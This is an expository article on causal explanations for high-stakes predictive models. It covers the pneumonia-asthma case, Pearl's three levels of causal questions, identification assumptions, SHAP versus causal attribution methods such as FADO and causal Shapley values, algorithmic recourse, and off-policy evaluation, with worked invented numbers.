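# Causal explanations for simulating decisions and detecting failures in high-stakes AI systems

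## What a causal explanation is and what it adds to a prediction

A causal explanation describes how an outcome, or a model's output, would change if someone changed a stated factor. Many hospitals, courts and public agencies use predictive models to inform decisions about people. Such a model might estimate from past records how likely a patient is to die or a defendant is to miss a court date. Someone then has to decide whether to admit the patient or release the defendant. But doctors and judges were already making these decisions when the records were created, so the estimate describes how people fared under those decisions. It can be very accurate without showing how they would fare under different ones.

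Causal explanations have two uses in this setting. The first is policy simulation, which estimates what would happen if an institution replaced one decision rule (a mapping from the facts of a case to an action) or public measure with another. The second is detecting failures in a running system by tracing a disparity between groups or a fall in accuracy to its cause.

The methods grew out of an old disagreement about when data can support causal conclusions. *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right* (Hernán, Hsu and Healy, 2018) recounts that the founders of modern statistics accepted such conclusions only from randomised experiments. Health and social scientists, who often cannot run experiments, kept asking causal questions, sometimes with bad results. For example, a generation of doctors believed that hormone therapy after menopause reduced heart disease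 because of analyses that ignored basic points about causation. By about 2000, work in epidemiology, economics, statistics and computer science had produced a largely unified theory of when and how non-experimental data can support causal conclusions.

### The pneumonia and asthma case

In the mid-1990s a large research project set out to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks gave the most accurate predictions. A competing method produced readable rules, one of which was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou et al., 2015) explains that the pattern was real. Doctors usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the care worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia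 patients.

The researchers dropped the neural networks and used logistic regression, a simpler and more readable model. They could have fixed the asthma problem, but they worried that the networks might contain similar patterns that nobody could see. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a new type of readable model to 14,199 patients from the project, of whom 10.86% had died, and it learned the same asthma pattern. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause.

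The table uses invented numbers to illustrate the mechanism. In this example, a hospital can only send a pneumonia patient to intensive care or home, and the two middle columns give the risk that every patient in the group would face under each option.

| Invented figures | Share sent to intensive care | Death risk in intensive care | Death risk at home | Deaths in the records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
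| Asthma | 90% | 5% | 30% | 7.5% |
| No asthma | 10% | 4% | 12% | 11.2% |

The last column follows from the others. For asthma it is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 30% = 7.5%, and for everyone else 0.1 × 4% + 0.9 × 12% = 11.2%. Asthma looks protective, although patients with asthma are worse off under either option. A model that predicts 7.5% for them is correct about the records, and a million more records would only make that estimate more precise. But if the hospital starts sending home anyone whose predicted risk is below 10%, every patient with asthma goes home, and their risk rises to 30%, which increases deaths from 75 to 300 per 1,000 such patients.

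Caruana and colleagues propose to repair the model by deleting the asthma term, or by having an expert redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. In the invented hospital, if one patient in ten has asthma, deletion gives everybody the overall death rate of about 10.8%, still far below 30%. Redrawing the term means guessing the missing number. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023), in *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?*, object to the repair for a related reason. They credit the readable model with exposing the problem, but they think the problem was misidentified. The model estimated how likely a patient was to survive with usual inpatient care, while its users wanted to know how likely the patient was to survive if sent home. The original researchers had openly assumed that the two probabilities would be close for low-risk patients, but they weren't close for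 patients with asthma.

*Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023) defines the target quantity differently, as the risk of death if all patients received care of the same quality. That is reasonable, but it doesn't specify which care. In the invented hospital, the risk is 5% with asthma and 4% without if everyone goes to intensive care, and 30% and 12% if everyone goes home. Asthma therefore adds either one or eighteen percentage points of risk depending on the care, so a causal question needs to specify the action.

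### Three kinds of question

*Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) sorts questions into three levels, and the pneumonia case has an example of each.

Questions of association are about what tends to go together, such as how often pneumonia patients with asthma die. The answer is written P(y | x), the probability of outcome y among cases where we see x, and in this example it is 7.5%. Ordinary machine learning works at this level.

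A question of intervention is about what would happen if we acted, such as what share of patients with asthma would die if the hospital sent them all home. The answer is 30%. Pearl writes this kind of probability as P(y | do(x)), where do(X = x) means that someone sets X to x from outside, whatever its value would otherwise have been.

A counterfactual question is about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. For example, a woman with asthma went to intensive care and survived, and we want to know whether she would have died at home. We write this kind of probability as P(yₓ | x′, y′), which is the probability that the outcome would have been y had X been x, given that X was in fact x′ and the outcome was in fact y′.

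Pearl's central claim is that a question at one level needs information from that level or a higher one. We cannot tell from sales records alone what would happen if a shop doubled its price, because customers may react differently than they did when prices rose for other reasons. We also cannot tell from an experiment alone what would have happened to a treated patient without the drug, since nobody can rerun the experiment on that patient.

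Even when both risks in the table are known exactly, they don't settle the top-level question of how likely the surviving woman would have been to die at home. If everyone who dies in intensive care would also have died at home, then intensive care saves 25 in every 100 patients with asthma, and her chance of having died at home is 25 out of 95, or 26.3%. If everyone who dies in intensive care would have lived at home, her chance is 30 out of 95, or 31.6%. No quantity of records or trials can narrow that range without a further assumption about how the treatment works. The range is narrow here, but with other numbers it can be so wide that it is nearly useless. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) states that each step up the ladder requires strictly stronger assumptions or data.

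*Statistics in the Age of AI* (2026) shows why even a good predictor may not answer a causal question, by defining the target of each analysis. The target of prediction is the function f that minimises the expected error E[ℓ(Y, f(X))] between outcome and forecast. The target of a causal analysis may instead be the average effect E[Y(1) − Y(0)], the mean difference between outcomes with and without an action. A lower prediction error does not establish how accurate an estimate of that effect is, and knowing the average effect is not enough to forecast individual outcomes well.

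A program that plays the board game Go is an exception. Hernán and colleagues point out that it can predict what any move would lead to, because the rules are known and it can play as many games as needed. Prediction and causal inference are then equivalent for choosing a move. Hospitals and child protection agencies don't have known rules that would let them predict the results of their decisions in this way.

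### Structural causal models and potential outcomes

A structural causal model is a set of equations, with a graph, for how each variable arises from its causes. Karimi (2026), in *Position: Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise*, gives the standard definition: background variables from outside the model, variables inside it, one equation for each inside variable, and a probability distribution over the background. For the invented hospital, let Z stand for asthma, A for the action (1 for intensive care, 0 for home) and Y for death:

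Z = f(U₁)

A = g(Z, U₂)

Y = h(Z, A, U₃)

The U terms are background factors, such as a patient's general frailty or the number of free beds that night. The graph has arrows from Z to A, from Z to Y and from A to Y.

The intervention do(A = 0) replaces this model's equation for A with A = 0 and leaves f and h unchanged. The records follow the distribution P(z) P(a | z) P(y | z, a), and the intervention removes the middle factor, which describes the doctors' habit of sending patients with asthma to intensive care. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch et al., 2022) uses the example of a lawn sprinkler. Seeing the sprinkler on is evidence about the season, and therefore about rain, unless you turned it on yourself.

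A counterfactual takes more work to compute. One first infers the case's background values from what happened to it, then makes the edit and recomputes the outcome with those same values. The result depends on the equations themselves, so the surviving woman's question has no single answer until somebody chooses a form for h.

Statisticians and epidemiologists often prefer a second notation, in which Yᵃ, called a potential outcome, is the outcome a case would have under action a. In the structural model, Yᵃ is the value of Y after do(A = a). Each patient has a Y¹ and a Y⁰, but we see only the one that matches the care received. Hernán and Robins's textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) illustrates this with an imaginary table of twenty Greek gods and heroes and their fates with and without a heart transplant. Ten would die if all had the transplant and ten if none did, so the average effect is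 zero. But the transplant would kill six who would otherwise have lived and save six who would otherwise have died. Treating only the six it would save would cut deaths from ten to four. Real data never contain both outcomes for the same patient, so a workable rule has to rely on recorded features that separate those who benefit from those who don't.

### Confounders, mediators and colliders

A variable's place in the graph determines whether an analyst should adjust for it, meaning compare only cases that share its value.

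A confounder is a common cause of the action and the outcome. A long criminal record makes a judge more likely to detain a defendant and may also be associated with a higher risk of reoffending, so a raw comparison of detained and released defendants can mix the effect of detention with existing differences in risk. In the pneumonia case, asthma confounds the comparison between patients treated in intensive care and those sent home. Analysts need to adjust for such confounders.

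A mediator lies on the path from the action to the outcome. For example, smoking in pregnancy lowers birthweight, and low birthweight raises the risk that an infant dies. An estimate of smoking's total effect on infant death should not adjust for birthweight, because that would remove the part of the effect that occurs through birthweight.

A collider is a common effect of two variables. Suppose an agency opens a file on a family after either a report of violence or a parent's drug conviction. Among open files, the two will tend to be negatively correlated even if they are unrelated in the population, because a family without one must have had the other. Birthweight is a collider as well as a mediator, since smoking is only one of its causes. Hernán and colleagues describe the resulting "birthweight paradox", in which low-weight babies die less often if their mothers smoked. The usual explanation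 is that a low-weight baby of a non-smoker is more likely to be small for some other, more deadly reason. An automatic procedure that picks variables by strength of association will still pick birthweight.

Hospital admission may also be a collider in the pneumonia records. If asthma and severe pneumonia each lead to admission, then admitted patients with asthma will on average have milder pneumonia than other admitted patients. This could make asthma look protective even without better care. Caruana and colleagues attribute the pattern to intensive care, which probably explains most of it, but records of admitted patients alone are not enough to separate the two effects.

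### Explaining the model and explaining the world

"Why did this patient get a low risk score?" is a question about a piece of software. Anyone with access can change an input, rerun the program and see how the output changes. Attribution scores such as SHAP, which divide a prediction among its inputs, address the same kind of question. "What would lower this patient's risk?" sounds similar but is about the patient, and nobody can return the patient to an earlier state, change something and observe the new outcome.

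CHAI's *Causality in Explainable AI*, a post from a British research hub on causality in healthcare AI, describes a model that correctly classified a brain scan as cancerous. An explanation tool showed that the model had based its classification on the eyeball, which caused the model's output but not the tumour.

In *Causal Explanations and XAI*, Beckers (2022) gives the example of a bank that grants a loan if income plus five times savings exceeds 225,000. People with savings above 1,000,000 tend to rent a safety deposit box, and everyone in the records who has a box also gets a loan. A model could therefore predict approval from the box alone and be right about everyone in the records who has one. But renting a box would not get an applicant a loan, whereas raising her savings to 45,001 would, whatever her income. Beckers adds that useful advice must also include what the applicant should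 not change. Savings in his example are the initial deposit plus three tenths of income, so an applicant with an income of 50,000 and a deposit of 25,000 has savings of 40,000 and qualifies. If the bank tells him that his income and deposit are enough, and he then spends 20,000 of his savings, he no longer qualifies.

Policy simulation needs an explanation of the world. A faithful explanation of the pneumonia model would show that asthma lowers the score, and a hospital that planned admissions on that basis would kill people. Detecting failures may need explanations of both the world and the model. The eyeball is a fault in the model, and one finds it by looking inside the model. But after the invented hospital starts sending patients with asthma home, the model still predicts 7.5% while the hospital records 30%. The explanation of how the model scores a given patient stays the same, because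 only the care has changed.

Karimi goes further and argues that every question in explainable AI is ultimately about a causal model, either of the world or of the program. He proves that the true causal model would be enough to answer all of them. This result is less significant than it might seem, because he defines a correct answer as whatever the true causal model implies. The proof also doesn't provide a way to find that model.

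### The assumptions that link records to effects

Identification means showing that a causal quantity can be computed from the available data under stated assumptions. The standard assumptions for the average effect of a single action are the following.

No unmeasured confounding means that, among cases with the same recorded features Z, the action A that a case received is unrelated to the outcome Yᵃ it would have had under each action a. This is written Yᵃ ⊥ A | Z, where ⊥ means "is independent of". *Using Propensity Scores for Causal Inference* calls this conditional exchangeability and treats it as the core of causal inference from observational data. It would fail in the invented hospital if doctors kept intensive care for the sickest patients with asthma and the records did not show who was sickest.

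Overlap, also called positivity, means that every kind of case had some chance of receiving each action: 0 < P(A = a | Z = z) < 1 for every z that occurs. *Improving the design of observational studies in orthopaedics* notes that overlap fails where doctors rarely or never use a treatment in some group of patients.

Actions must be well defined and have no spillover between cases. If a case received action a, its recorded outcome must be its potential outcome under a: Y = Yᵃ whenever A = a. This requires "intensive care" to mean a single treatment, or several versions that work equally well. *Causal Reasoning and Inference in Epidemiology* (Didelez, 2025) gives "former smoker" as a treatment that fails this requirement, since no trial could assign people a smoking history. One case's outcome must also not depend on the actions other cases receive: Yᵢ(a₁, …, aₙ) = Yᵢ(aᵢ). Vaccination violates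 this, as would a rule that sent so many patients to intensive care that the unit ran short of nurses.

Together these give a formula. Within each group z, the first assumption lets the patients who received a stand in for the whole group, overlap guarantees that there are some, and the third lets us use their recorded outcomes. Averaging over the groups gives

P(Yᵃ = 1) = Σ P(Y = 1 | A = a, Z = z) P(Z = z), summed over z.

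In the invented hospital, one patient in ten has asthma. A raw comparison shows death rates of 4.5% in intensive care and 12.2% at home, a gap of 7.7 points. The formula gives 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 4% = 4.1% in intensive care and 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 12% = 13.8% at home, a gap of 9.7 points. The raw comparison understates the benefit of intensive care because half the patients there have asthma.

Randomising the action makes the first assumption hold by design, and analysts can look for gaps in overlap. Otherwise, *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* says that the case for the assumptions has to rest on theory and outside evidence, because statistical tests cannot fully check them. Pearl illustrates this with a graph of the same shape as the pneumonia one. It has no testable implications, so no data could count for or against it. Hernán and colleagues conclude that no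 algorithm can measure the accuracy of a causal estimate from observational data the way a test set measures the accuracy of a prediction.

The real pneumonia study had a more basic problem. According to Lasko and colleagues, its data were on hospitalised patients, but the question was about sending people home. Overlap did not hold for that action in any patient, with or without asthma, so reweighting those records could not have answered the question.

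## Inputs that drive a prediction and inputs that would change the outcome

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) gives each of a model's inputs a predictive attribution, a score that describes the model rather than the world. Someone who wants to change the outcome needs a causal attribution, a score for how much the real outcome would change if they intervened on the input.

### How SHAP divides up a prediction

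The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among the players. SHAP treats the inputs as players and divides the gap between one prediction and the average prediction. The calculation starts with every input unknown, so the expected prediction is simply the average. It then reveals the inputs one at a time and records how far each one moves the expected prediction. The movement can depend on the order, so the method averages over all orders. Input i receives

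φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], summed over every set S of inputs that excludes i.

Here n is the number of inputs and v(S) is the expected prediction when we know only the inputs in S. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. The scores always add up to the gap.

*Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) uses a bank that, as in Beckers's example, approves a loan if salary plus five times savings reaches $225,000. In the paper's simulated population, salaries average $100,000 and savings average three tenths of salary, so the average total is 100,000 + 5 × 30,000 = 250,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 has a total of 200,000, which is 50,000 below average. Revealing his salary lowers the expected total by 25,000, and revealing his savings lowers it by 5 × 5,000 = 25,000,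 regardless of the order. SHAP therefore gives each input a score of −25,000.

This calculation is the marginal version, which fills in unknown inputs with values from the whole population, whatever the known inputs are. The conditional version uses values from people who resemble the applicant on the known inputs. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out that the two agree only when the inputs are independent. The marginal version can create people who don't exist, such as a high earner with a low earner's savings, while the conditional version can give credit to an input the model ignores. Sarpong and Commey also cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

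Neither version uses any information about whether the applicant would repay, because the formula contains only the model and the distribution of its inputs. An input with a high score may still be worth changing, but we can't tell that from the score alone.

### Five small causal structures

Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026), in *FADO*, define a quantity that does involve the real outcome, the feature intervention effect:

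Δᵢ = E[Y | do(Xᵢ = 1)] − E[Y | do(Xᵢ = −1)]

They first rescale each feature to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. They then define a feature's effect as the average outcome if everyone's value were one standard deviation above the mean, minus the average outcome if everyone's value were one standard deviation below. They divide this difference by the outcome's standard deviation to make effects comparable across datasets. One weakness is that the effect is zero if high and low values do equal harm, as they might for blood pressure. Flaxman and colleagues checked 149 features from real datasets for this kind of pattern and found it in three.

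They then compare SHAP scores with true effects in five small causal models. The table adds a lung cancer example for each model, and its last column gives the estimates from FADO, their own method. The numbers are averages over 50 random versions of each model.

| Structure | Feature, with illustration | Predictive? | Causal? | True effect | SHAP | FADO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct cause | Smoking, which causes cancer | Yes | Yes | 1.33 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
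| Confounded feature | Stained fingers, which share a cause (smoking) with cancer | No | No | 0 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Mediator | Tar in the lungs, on the path from smoking to cancer | Yes | Yes | 1.58 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Cause upstream of the mediator | Smoking, when the model also has tar | No | Yes | 1.08 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Descendant of the outcome | Chemotherapy, which follows from cancer | Yes | No | 0 | 0.52 | 0.00 |
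| Collider | A chest scan, which either workplace screening or cancer can lead to | Yes | No | 0 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

SHAP gives almost the same score to the direct cause, the descendant and the collider, although only the direct cause affects the outcome. A reader can't tell from these scores that discouraging smoking prevents cancer but cancelling scans does not.

Smoking, by contrast, is the upstream cause, but it adds almost nothing to the prediction once the model has a measure of tar, and its SHAP score falls to 0.08. A health agency that ranked its options by SHAP would put smoking near the bottom.

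Stained fingers, the confounded feature, get a low SHAP score only because smoking is also in the data. If the data left out smoking, stained fingers would become a useful predictor of cancer but would still have no effect on it. An input's SHAP score therefore depends partly on which other inputs are in the data.

### How FADO learns effects from simulated data

FADO is a neural network that estimates all the feature intervention effects in a table of records at once. Training it required many tables with known effects, but the effects in real tables are rarely known. Flaxman and colleagues therefore drew random structural causal models, simulated a table from each, and calculated the effects from the equations. They trained the network to predict these effects from the table alone. The causal models came from eleven families, including linear models, curved models and some with a hidden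 confounder. After 150,000 training steps, the network could take a new table with 3 to 15 features and estimate the effect of each feature.

In theory, a perfectly trained network of this kind averages the effects from every causal model in the training families that could have produced the table, weighting each model by its probability given the table.

Flaxman and colleagues tested FADO on 200 new models from each family. The correlation between estimated and true effects was 0.95 for linear models and 0.74 for linear models with a hidden confounder. A baseline that used each feature's plain correlation with the outcome scored 0.62 and 0.60. FADO's estimates for features with no effect averaged 0.02 in the linear models and 0.17 in those with a hidden confounder. In a separate test with hidden confounders, FADO's correlation was 0.83 and SHAP's was 0.48. These comparisons give FADO an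 advantage because the test models came from the families it was trained on.

More data can't always close the remaining gap. Suppose X and Y are both normally distributed, with a correlation of 0.6. The feature intervention effect of X is 1.2 if X causes Y and 0 if Y causes X, but both causal models produce the same records. A network that assigns them equal probability should estimate the effect as 0.6, which gives a squared error of 0.36 in either case. Flaxman and colleagues prove that no method using only the records can guarantee a smaller expected error across the two cases. Knowing that X happened before Y would rule out the second model, but that information has to come from outside the records.

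FADO did worse on some real data. In one marketing experiment, a company sent an email to randomly chosen customers and recorded who visited its website. Flaxman and colleagues added a noisy copy of the outcome to the data. SHAP ranked the copy first, and FADO gave it an effect of 1.03, although its true effect is zero. FADO estimated the email's effect as −0.01, while the experiment measured it as 0.22. The copy is a descendant of the outcome, a structure that FADO had handled perfectly in the small simulations.

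On 124 real randomised trials, FADO's estimates of the treatment effect correlated at 0.85 with the trial results. This is encouraging, but randomisation had already removed the confounding that makes hospital and court records difficult. FADO's uncertainty estimates are unreliable. In linear models where the direction of causation can't be inferred from the records, its 95% intervals contained the true effect only 39% of the time. Flaxman and colleagues recommend using FADO to rank features, not to estimate effect sizes. They also suggest closely examining features on which FADO and SHAP disagree, which seems the safest use of FADO for now.

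### Causal Shapley values and the Causal Attribution Score

*Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) keeps the Shapley formula but changes v(S) to E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)], where f is the model and x_S are the known inputs. This averages the model's output over the values the unknown inputs could take if someone had set the known ones from outside.

This changes the scores of the loan applicant. Setting his salary to $75,000 also lowers his expected savings to $22,500, so the expected total falls by 62,500, from 250,000 to 187,500. Setting his savings to their actual value then raises the total by 12,500. If his savings are set first, his expected salary doesn't change, and each input lowers the total by 25,000 as before. Averaged over the two orders, the scores are −43,750 for salary and −6,250 for savings. The salary score consists of a direct effect of −25,000 on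 the total and an indirect effect of −18,750 through savings.

A variant uses only the orders in which causes come before their effects. It assigns −62,500 to salary and +12,500 to savings, which is positive because the applicant has saved more than expected for his salary. Heskes and colleagues think the better choice between the two may depend on context.

Heskes and colleagues discuss an argument by Janzing and colleagues that the marginal version is already the right causal explanation of a program, because anyone can type a different salary into the software without changing the savings field. That is a good argument if the question is about the software. But Heskes and colleagues want explanations that also reflect how the inputs affect each other in the world, and the marginal version leaves out all of these indirect effects.

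But causal Shapley values still explain the prediction rather than the outcome. If a model uses chemotherapy to predict cancer, changing whether a patient receives chemotherapy changes the prediction, so chemotherapy gets a large score even though it didn't cause the cancer. Flaxman and colleagues tested the method with the true causal model. In linear models, its scores had a correlation of 0.59 with the true effects on the outcome, slightly lower than scores based on plain correlation. Do-Shapley, a related method that attributes the outcome itself, reached 0.95 with the same causal model.

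*CAS* (Georgiades and Varnava, 2026) also attributes the outcome. Its Causal Attribution Score starts with a list of possible actions, each with a baseline level and a target level. The value v(S) is the expected outcome for people with given characteristics if the actions in S are at their target levels and the rest are at baseline. The Shapley formula divides the combined effect among the actions, and each action's score is the absolute value of its share divided by the sum of the absolute values of all the shares. Georgiades and Varnava describe the score as a way of reporting Shapley values, not a new kind of Shapley value. The score also requires the identification assumptions from the previous section.

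The score is most useful when actions interact. In simulations with three interacting actions, its average error was 0.107, compared with 0.173 for a score that considered each action alone and 0.213 for one based on population averages. When Georgiades and Varnava removed the interactions, its advantage over the single-action score disappeared. The score doesn't show whether an effect is positive or negative, so if one drug raises survival by four percentage points and another lowers it by four, each gets 50%. Georgiades and Varnava also provide a signed version and warn that anyone choosing an action needs the original effects.

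A related score ranks characteristics by how much they explain differences in a treatment's estimated effect. In a Pennsylvania experiment that offered some unemployed people a bonus for finding work, having exactly one dependent ranked thirteenth for predicting how long someone stayed unemployed but second for explaining differences in the bonus's estimated effect. Nobody knows the true ranking, and the underlying estimates were unstable. For the same typical person, the estimated effect on the logarithm of unemployment duration was −0.075 in the main analysis and averaged −0.155 over five reruns.

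### Advice to individuals

A rejected applicant usually cares less about scores than about what to do next. Researchers call this problem algorithmic recourse. A common approach is to find the nearest counterfactual explanation, which is the smallest change to the person's inputs that would reverse the decision:

minimise dist(x, x₀) subject to h(x) ≠ h(x₀)

Here x₀ is the person's actual inputs, h is the model's decision, and dist measures how different two sets of inputs are. The loan applicant is 25,000 short, so this approach might produce the advice to raise his salary to $100,000 or his savings to $30,000.

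Karimi and colleagues object that this shows people where they need to be but not how to get there. It also ignores the effects that one input has on another. In their example, people save three tenths of any extra salary. A raise of r therefore adds r to the total directly and 5 × 0.3r = 1.5r through savings, for a total increase of 2.5r. The applicant needs 2.5r = 25,000, so a raise of $10,000 is enough, compared with the $25,000 raise in the nearest counterfactual. His salary becomes $85,000, his savings become $28,000, and the total is 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000.

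Ignoring these effects can also produce advice that doesn't work. A farming team's model might predict a higher rice yield at a higher altitude. But moving the paddy 100 metres uphill also makes it about 1°C cooler, so the predicted yield may not rise. Karimi and colleagues prove that changing the suggested inputs is generally guaranteed to produce the suggested result only if those inputs don't affect other inputs.

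Their alternative is to search for the set of actions that takes the least effort, using a structural causal model to predict what each set would lead to. In German credit data, the nearest counterfactual for one 32-year-old man whom the model had classified as risky was being 38. Their method suggested waiting one year and asking for $800 less. Across 50 rejected applicants, the standard advice took on average 39% more effort than theirs with a logistic regression model and 65% more with a decision tree. These figures depend on a causal graph and a measure of effort that the researchers chose, and no applicant followed the advice. They show how much a causal model can matter if it is correct.

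The advice can fail if the causal model is wrong. Suppose the loan applicant gets his raise but spends all of it on higher rent. His total is then 85,000 + 125,000 = 210,000, and the bank rejects him again. Karimi and colleagues assume that the equations are fully known and that there are no hidden confounders.

### Changing the score or improving the outcome

Correct advice about how to get the loan may not improve the applicant's ability to repay it. *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2021) proposes recommending only actions that improve both the prediction and the real outcome. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (2022) calls improving the prediction "acceptance" and improving the real outcome "improvement", and criticises earlier causal recourse for aiming only at acceptance.

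Opening dummy credit card accounts to raise a credit score is an example of acceptance without improvement. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 200 of a lender's 1,000 applicants have several cards and 95% of them repay, compared with 80% of the other 800. A model trained on these records will favour people with several cards. If 400 of the others open extra cards and are no more likely to repay than before, the group with several cards grows to 600, of whom 190 + 320 = 510 repay, or 85%. The gap between the groups shrinks from 15 points to 5. When the lender retrains its model, having several cards will count for much less, and the advice to open them will stop working.

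Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, model this cycle mathematically. The score is a weighted sum of the inputs, and each applicant takes the action that raises it most after subtracting the cost. With quadratic costs, the best action is

a* = (κ/2) C⁻¹ G w

where w contains the model's weights, C the costs of different actions, G the effects of actions on the inputs, and κ controls how strongly people respond. The effect of an action on the real outcome doesn't appear in this formula. Applicants will game the score whenever that is the cheapest way to raise it, so the lender has to choose weights that make real improvement worthwhile.

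Avasarala and colleagues look for such weights by simulating how applicants would respond to a model, updating their inputs and actual outcomes, retraining, and repeating until the model stops changing. They prove that this process converges if applicants don't respond too strongly. On real and partly simulated credit data, they report that accounting for causal effects reduced the incentive to manipulate inputs that don't affect repayment, though the lender still needs to know which inputs those are.

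### Can causal methods repair explainable AI?

Chou, Moreira and colleagues (2021) think explainable AI needs causal methods. In *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, they reviewed algorithms that generate counterfactual explanations for any type of model and concluded that these algorithms lack a basis in causal theory. In their view, the major ones produce spurious correlations that can mislead the people who rely on them.

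Sarpong and Commey are more doubtful about what causal language can add to attribution scores. They write that most such scores become causal only under assumptions that are "rarely stated and even more rarely satisfied". In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) propose replacing after-the-fact explanations of opaque models with tests by domain experts, who would check the models' predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes.

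Comparing predictions with real outcomes is worthwhile, but it wouldn't have exposed the asthma problem, because the pneumonia model's predictions matched the records. An expert might have noticed that the pattern contradicted medical knowledge, but only by using a causal model of asthma.

The objection about assumptions is harder to answer, and FADO's results with hidden confounders support it, but it also applies to the simpler methods. Telling an applicant to raise his salary by $25,000 assumes that a raise has no effect on his savings. That is also a causal claim, and probably a worse one than "people save three tenths of a raise". The bank can at least check the three-tenths claim against what happens to customers' savings after they get a raise.

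## Estimating the effect of a new decision rule from past records

Advice to a loan applicant concerns one person, but a hospital considering a new decision rule needs to know how its patients would fare on average. Trying an untested rule on patients is risky. Off-policy evaluation instead estimates the rule's value from data collected under a different rule.

A rule π assigns the action π(Z) to a case with recorded features Z. Its value is the average outcome if every case received the action the rule assigns:

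V(π) = E[Yᵃ], with a = π(Z)

The outcome Y here is death, so the value is a death rate and lower is better. A second invented hospital has records on 1,000 patients.

| Invented records | Patients | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe, treated | 300 | 90 | 30% |
| Severe, untreated | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| Mild, treated | 120 | 6 | 5% |
| Mild, untreated | 480 | 24 | 5% |

In total, 170 patients (17%) died. The treatment lowers severe patients' risk of death by 20 percentage points and makes no difference to mild patients. But doctors mostly treat severe cases, so the death rate was higher among treated patients (22.9%) than among untreated ones (12.8%), which makes the treatment appear harmful in a naive comparison.

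A proposed rule would treat every severe patient and no mild ones. It would change the care of 220 patients: the 100 severe patients doctors left untreated and the 120 mild patients they treated.

### Outcome modelling and weighting

One approach is to predict each patient's outcome under the action the new rule would assign, and then average the predictions:

V̂ = (1/n) Σ q̂(Zᵢ, π(Zᵢ))

Here q̂(z, a) is the estimated average outcome for cases with features z that received action a. Epidemiologists call this calculation the g-formula. It extends the adjustment formula from the pneumonia example by letting the action differ between patients. Under the proposed rule, the estimated death rate is 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 5% = 15%, two percentage points below the current rate.

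Analysts can read q̂ off the table when there are only two kinds of patient, but with fifty laboratory values they must estimate it with a statistical model, which may be wrong. Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, point out that analysts fit this model without reference to the new rule. The model may therefore be most accurate for combinations of patient and action that the new rule would rarely produce.

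Inverse probability weighting needs no model of outcomes. It keeps the cases whose actual treatment matches the rule and weights each one by the inverse of its probability of receiving that treatment:

V̂ = (1/n) Σ 1[Aᵢ = π(Zᵢ)] Yᵢ / p̂(Aᵢ | Zᵢ)

The term 1[…] equals 1 if the action matches and 0 otherwise. Doctors treated 75% of severe patients, so each treated severe patient counts as 1/0.75 = 1.33 patients. They left 80% of mild patients untreated, so each untreated mild patient counts as 1/0.8 = 1.25. The weighted deaths are 90 × 1.33 + 24 × 1.25 = 150 per 1,000, again 15%. *Statistical Methods to Adjust for Treatment Switching in Real‐World Clinical Studies* describes the weighted patients as a pseudo-population in which treatment no longer depends on the measured confounders.

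Dudík and colleagues think weighting is usually less biased, because institutions tend to understand their own past decisions better than they understand outcomes. But it is also less precise, since a few patients with large weights can dominate the estimate. The effective sample size measures this loss:

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw² = 1,000² / (300 × 1.33² + 480 × 1.25²) ≈ 779

The estimate is roughly as precise as a plain average over 779 patients. Almost all of the loss in precision comes from dropping the 220 patients whose care didn't match the rule. A rule that treats everyone would also have a death rate of 15%, but the effective sample size for that estimate is only 283, because each of the 120 treated mild patients has to represent five mild patients.

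### Doubly robust estimation

The doubly robust estimator starts with the outcome model's predictions and uses the weighted records to correct them:

V̂ = (1/n) Σ { q̂(Zᵢ, π(Zᵢ)) + 1[Aᵢ = π(Zᵢ)] (Yᵢ − q̂(Zᵢ, Aᵢ)) / p̂(Aᵢ | Zᵢ) }

Suppose the outcome model wrongly predicts that 20% of treated severe patients die. Outcome modelling alone then gives a death rate of 11%. The model predicted 60 deaths among the 300 treated severe patients, but 90 died. Weighting the 30 extra deaths by 1.33 adds 40 deaths per 1,000 patients, which brings the estimate back to 15%.

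Now suppose the outcome model is right, but the analyst mistakenly believes that doctors treated 60% of severe patients, when they actually treated 75%. Weighting alone gives 90/0.6 + 30 = 180 deaths per 1,000, or 18%. The doubly robust estimate is still 15%, because the model's errors average zero and still do after being multiplied by the wrong weights.

If the analyst makes both mistakes, the estimate is 11% + 5% = 16%. Dudík and colleagues prove that the bias is the average product of the two errors:

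bias = E[(q̂ − q)(1 − p/p̂)]

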